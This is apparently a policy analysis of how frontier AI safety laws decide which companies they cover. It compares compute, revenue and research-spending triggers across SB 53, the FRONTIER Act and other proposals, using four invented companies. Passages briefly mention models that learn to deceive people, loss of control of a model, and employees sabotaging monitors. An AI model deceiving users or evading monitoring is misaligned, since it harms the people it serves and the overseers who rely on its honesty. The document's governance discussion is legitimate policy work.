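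There is good evidence that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

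In Illinois, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, which prevents the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient. Legislators could have the state assign auditors and pay them from a fund that developers finance. The experiment on pollution audits doesn't show how well this would work for AI, because a second auditor can check a pollution reading by measuring again, but can't check the quality of a safety committee that way.

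The opposing view is that strict standards would be premature. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote, says that governments may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait. It favors letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices while outsiders verify their claims. Officials can then learn which practices work before requiring them. A detailed standard could also favor the methods of the largest developers, whose staff would probably help write it.

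The shortage of experts supports this caution. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves are legal and often useful, but they show how hard it will be to find auditors who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies. A strict independence rule could leave Illinois with very few qualified auditors.

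Flexibility is much easier to justify for technical standards than for governance. Nobody yet knows how best to test a model for deception, and a testing rule written this year might soon be useless. But legislators can, without settling that question, require a developer to give someone other than the chief executive the power to halt a training run, or require that directors receive safety findings directly. They could also let state officials read the full audit report. Companies in other industries have long experience with such rules, and OpenAI has already accepted some similar conditions from two states.

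Such rules can also fail in practice. A chief executive can fill a committee with friends, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff overturned a decision the board was entitled to make. A legal requirement would still make some evasions harder. If a statute protected a safety committee's power to halt a run, for example, a company could not remove that power by publishing a new framework and a justification 30 days later.

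## Laws triggered by the company: designs and limits

A model-triggered law would not yet apply to a company whose first large model is two years away, even though a rule protecting its safety committee's power to halt a training run could already be useful. Several proposals would therefore base coverage partly or wholly on the company's characteristics, mainly its revenue and AI spending.

### The proposed triggers

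Ball and Ramakrishnan offer illustrative wording for a trigger that is based on research spending and doesn't require a model. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on qualifying AI research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Research qualifies if its goal is a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better. A company that spent $2 billion on software for reading medical scans would probably not be covered. Legislators could change the amount or count only spending on compute.

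Anthropic (2026) proposed a hybrid trigger in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, if they also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research costs above $1 billion. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic had earlier suggested ways to exempt small firms, including a revenue cutoff of about $100 million.

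The most detailed proposal is a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer, together with its affiliates, has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.
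- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

A June draft had instead used SB 53's revenue test of $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call. Representative Scott Franklin said in a statement released by Rep. Obernolte's office that basing coverage on research spending would spare smaller innovators. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, proposes another hybrid that combines the 10^26 threshold with at least $100 million spent on training AI models in the past year.

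None of these proposals is law. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and it was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 2027. Semafor reported in September that senators from both parties were preparing a rival bill but had not released its text.

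Anthropic has also turned its framework into a draft bill and shown it to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls it an early, private draft and describes its coverage only by the June thresholds, which the bill may change. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to stop a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the company could challenge it in court.

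### Four invented companies

The differences between the triggers are easiest to see with examples.

The first company, the seller, has several models above 10^26 operations. In each of the past three years, it has earned $8 billion and spent $6 billion on AI research.

The lab spends $2 billion a year on research. It has no revenue and no finished model, but it plans a first training run of 3 × 10^26 operations.

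The conglomerate earns $20 billion a year from older businesses and $2 billion from AI, and spends $3 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. It has trained 40 models with 5 × 10^25 operations each. Their combined training compute is 20 times the American threshold, but no single model reaches it.

The adapter is a small firm with $5 million in revenue. It downloads an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^23 more.

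| Trigger | Seller | Lab | Conglomerate | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered, with the heavier duties | Lighter duties only, from the start of its first large run | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Covered | Covered now, before any large run | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered once it develops a model over 10^25; unclear whether that means the start or end of training | Covered | Not covered |
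| FRONTIER Act | Covered, in the highest tier | Lighter duties only, from the start of its first large run | Not covered | Doubtful; lighter duties at most |
| ARI | Covered | Covered once its first large run has begun and it has spent $100 million on training in a year | Not covered | Not covered |

Every trigger covers the seller, so the choice of trigger matters mainly for the other three companies.

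The lab is the best argument for a trigger based only on spending. It may have valuable training methods and staff who could steal them, and it is making design choices that will shape its first model. SB 53 does not apply to it until the training run begins. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors promote it as a law tied to research spending, but it does little better because a company must also have $50 million in revenue to reach the large tier. The lab could spend $6 billion over three years and still not be required to have a safety framework. Dropping the revenue test would bring it into the large tier once its run began.

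The revenue test is less of a problem for companies that have started selling. A developer that earned $100 million over three years while spending $1.5 billion would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53.

Anthropic's framework covers the conglomerate only because the compute threshold is lower. If the conglomerate's models had each taken 9 × 10^24 operations, the framework would not cover the company, however much it spent. In that respect, the framework's trigger is still a model trigger with a company test added.

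The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward the 10^26 threshold, so the adapted model may itself be a frontier model. Under SB 53, coverage also depends on how much compute the person has used or intends to use, which probably excludes the adapter. The FRONTIER Act refers more loosely to training a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power", so an official could argue that the original run counts. The adapter would then have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Congress probably doesn't intend this, and a sentence excluding light fine-tuning would prevent it.

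### What a new trigger would change

If California replaced SB 53's trigger with the $1 billion spending test and changed nothing else, the conglomerate would have to publish a safety framework. The framework would be empty, because the Act requires it to apply to the company's "frontier models" and the conglomerate has none. Its internal-use summaries would also be empty, because the Act defines catastrophic risk by what a frontier model does. The change would at first mainly help the conglomerate's safety staff, since the Act's whistleblower rules cover dangers from foundation models of any size. To make the new trigger more effective, legislators would have to rewrite the duties so that they no longer depended on frontier models.

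Laws with similar triggers can also impose very different duties. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to describe how they protect "nonpublic" weights. That word makes clear that weights behind a commercial product are covered, which SB 53's "unreleased" leaves in doubt, but the clause still omits algorithmic secrets. Anthropic's framework would require a security program for the whole development environment, including training infrastructure and partners' access. Regular penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, would have to cover algorithmic secrets and insider threats. A spending trigger could apply these duties to the lab while its methods are still the only thing worth stealing.

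Neither proposal requires background checks. Legislators who want them for the few people with the most dangerous access have some reason to prefer a company trigger, because a saboteur may join a company years before its first large model exists.

The FRONTIER Act improves on SB 53's treatment of internal use and keeps the same compute threshold. A large developer would have to describe how it decides whether to use a frontier model internally at all, while SB 53's review clause applies only to extensive use. The Secretary could also suspend internal use that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours if its models were above the threshold. OpenAI's request to add a monitoring duty to SB 53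 would also keep the existing trigger.

The choice of trigger matters most for research direction, because a company makes many of its research choices before any model reaches a threshold. ARI would require confidential reports every quarter on how far a company has automated its research, and within four business days of any major change. But under ARI's trigger, the company would file nothing until its first large run began. A spending trigger would let officials ask about the company's methods while they were still easy to change. None of these proposals would specify which methods a company must avoid.

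Company triggers also suit governance rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring very large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their governance and safety practices are adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months, and officials could see the full report on request. This would fill two gaps in the state laws, which set no general standard of adequacy and, even in Illinois, give officials no explicit right to an unredacted audit.

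The bill's standard of adequacy is hard to apply. A company's precautions must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model speeds up drug research but has a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause an epidemic. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, depending on how many lives they think the drugs will save. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits, which may attract firms to the work but removes one reason for them to be careful.

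The FRONTIER Act could do less for safety culture than SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, lists no whistleblower protections. The bill's ban on misleading statements covers only transparency reports, so it would not apply to a company that lied in a press release about following its framework. The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's whistleblower rules might survive because they don't clearly fall under any of those subjects. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, would protect contractors as well as employees.

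### Split companies and creative accounting

A developer could try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting into four companies that each spend $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with such tricks. Labor law, for example, sometimes treats closely connected companies as a single employer, and banking law looks at who controls a company. An evasive split would also be easy to notice because so few firms work at the frontier.

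The reply is convincing if the statute adds up the spending of related companies. The FRONTIER Act is meant to do this, but it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might well reject such an odd reading, but Congress could fix the definition by adding the word "directly". Anthropic's framework doesn't mention affiliates.

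Truly independent firms are harder to deal with. A developer might buy its training data and half its experiments from contractors, or receive computing time from an investor in exchange for shares. Officials would have to decide which firm the research spending belonged to.

Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize compute thresholds partly because they raise so many measurement questions, but spending thresholds raise such questions too. Suppose a company with revenue above $50 million buys a data center for $4 billion and uses 30 percent of it for AI development. If the company counts that share when it pays, the total is $1.2 billion. If it spreads the cost over four years, only $900 million falls within a 36-month period, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a large developer. The bill addresses this by counting amounts "paid or incurred" however the company treats them in its accounts,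 but someone must still decide what share of the data center is used for AI development.

Accountants have more experience measuring research spending than anyone has counting training operations. Public companies already report research spending, and auditors check their accounts. Spending is also less likely than compute to fall when a company finds a more efficient training method, because the company will probably spend the savings on more research.

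The FRONTIER Act also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company that spends more on safety work moves closer to being covered. This could discourage safety spending, but excluding it would encourage companies to relabel ordinary research as safety work. Few companies spending close to $1 billion would cut their security budgets just to avoid publishing a framework.

### Dangerous models outside the largest companies

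A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to firms too small to meet any company trigger. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $8 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper. Many more companies could afford it, and few of them would spend $1 billion a year on research.

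Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law about the largest developers may not be enough, but argue that it will still be necessary because those developers will still pose distinctive risks, for example from deceptive models more capable than anyone else's. They admit they have no very good answer for the other firms. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They see a better case for investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

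Thresholds can be lowered as capabilities get cheaper, but the FRONTIER Act lets officials only raise them. Officials could keep the law from covering ordinary companies, but they would need a new act of Congress to extend it to a cheap and dangerous model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that European officials, by contrast, can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

Open-weight models make the problem worse. Because nobody can recall published weights, a company trigger is useful only if its duties apply before publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights may count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new transparency report even if the model was already on sale. But apart from the Secretary's emergency power, nothing in the bill forbids a risky release. If a foreign company publishes the weights, American officials may have no practical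 way to enforce the law against it.

People can also make models more capable without training them, which Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call "non-model gains" in *Position*. Users may give a model more computing time to answer, connect it to tools and other models, or combine it with restricted assets such as classified data. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues also note that outside teams with modest resources have built systems that find software flaws automatically, and that anyone can copy the method for building such a system once it is known.

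A company trigger doesn't cover these teams. If the adapter built an effective hacking system from an open model, it would still have only $5 million in revenue. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose supplementing rules about models with rules for frontier companies and oversight of cloud providers, AI agents, and the systems that others build on models. A cloud provider might notice a small customer using an unusual amount of computing power, though it could not easily tell an attack from a legitimate security test.

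This objection weakens the claim that a law covering the largest developers would deal with most of the danger, especially from misuse, though it is not a reason to leave those developers uncovered. It applies less to theft, sabotage and unsafe internal use, because a few well-funded companies still hold the most capable unreleased models.

### Costs for smaller competitors

Ball and Ramakrishnan present a high spending threshold as protection for start-ups, since a company with 50 employees would never have to hire compliance lawyers. Relative to budget, the cost is highest for firms just above the threshold. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget, but only 0.2 percent of a $10 billion one.

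Tiers reduce this burden. Under the FRONTIER Act, only very large developers would need a licensed verifier, while large ones would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The objection is also weaker when a law covers only companies that spend at least $1 billion, because small newcomers rarely spend that much. It would be stronger if the threshold were a few million dollars.

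Anthropic's role in writing a bill deserves some suspicion because its proposal would require practices it already largely follows, such as detailed reports on new models, and its competitors might find them more expensive to adopt. But the proposed trigger would cover Anthropic too, and penalties would rise with a company's global revenue. Whether each duty reduces risk matters more than who proposed it.

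### Whether officials can judge a company

Few people in government understand frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as a reason to regulate a handful of companies, which officials can follow more easily than a changing set of models. Their argument is persuasive about whom to cover. But enforcing duties that apply to a whole company requires more judgment, since officials need several kinds of expertise to check its hiring, security and decision-making.

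ARI wants the government to do the checking at first, and would give it special hiring powers and a team modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. ARI expects the government to run short of staff time before it runs short of competence, which seems optimistic when companies can pay experts much more. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers from the start, so officials would mainly have to judge the verifiers. That takes fewer people, but someone in government must still be able to recognize a bad assessment.

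An agency's limited skill is also a reason to limit its power. One of Anthropic's options would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as failing to file a report or giving an evaluator too little access, and not on its own estimate of a model's risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it could also leave officials unable to act on a danger that every evaluator had missed.

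Officials already intervene without such a law. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria, and CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. If these reports are accurate, refusing to pass a statute would not keep inexperienced officials out of these decisions. A statute could at least require officials to give written reasons and let a court review their decisions.

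### The case for regulating uses

Another approach is to regulate what people do with AI and leave developers alone. A bank that used a model to decide on loans would have to show that its decisions were fair, regardless of who trained the model or how much it cost. Developers could experiment freely, and agencies could apply what they already know about banking or medicine. These rules would also cover open models and small firms, which company triggers tend to miss.

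Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules on the use of AI can cost more than rules for developers because so many people use AI. Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm determined who saw the ad.

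This is a good argument against HB 1709, but it doesn't show that all rules about uses are as burdensome. A narrower law could cover only the final decision to hire or reject someone. The example also concerns discrimination, while the frontier laws concern catastrophic harm.

Their other objection is stronger. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a customer can rarely detect the deception and may be one of its victims. Legislators also can't predict every use of a general-purpose model. The difficulty is greater for company-level risks, because a thief can copy weights or an employee can sabotage a monitor before any customer uses the model. A rule about uses could cover some internal use, such as a developer trading on financial markets with its own model, but it would not govern how the developer guards its weights or whom it puts in charge of safety.

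The two approaches can coexist. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act says states could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. A state could therefore regulate a hospital's use of a model while federal officials supervised the company that trained it.

### Keeping coverage up to date

Any threshold written today will need changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect company triggers to need fewer, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. But Anthropic's suggested revenue cutoff has already risen fivefold, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors rewrote their trigger between June and July. Anthropic wants an agency to review coverage at least once a year and suggests that a capabilities test may eventually be better than a training compute test. ARI wants the regulator to switch to a capabilities test when one becomes workable.

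*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote, treats which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It argues that the state should not stop at SB 53 and will need better ways to evaluate developers and enough information about serious incidents.

If AI research becomes fully automated, a possibility the report also raises, more companies could resemble the conglomerate, which spends billions of dollars but has no model above 10^26 operations. California could prepare by keeping its compute trigger and also covering companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on research. This would cover both the lab and the conglomerate, but the duties that now apply only to frontier models would still have to be rewritten for them.
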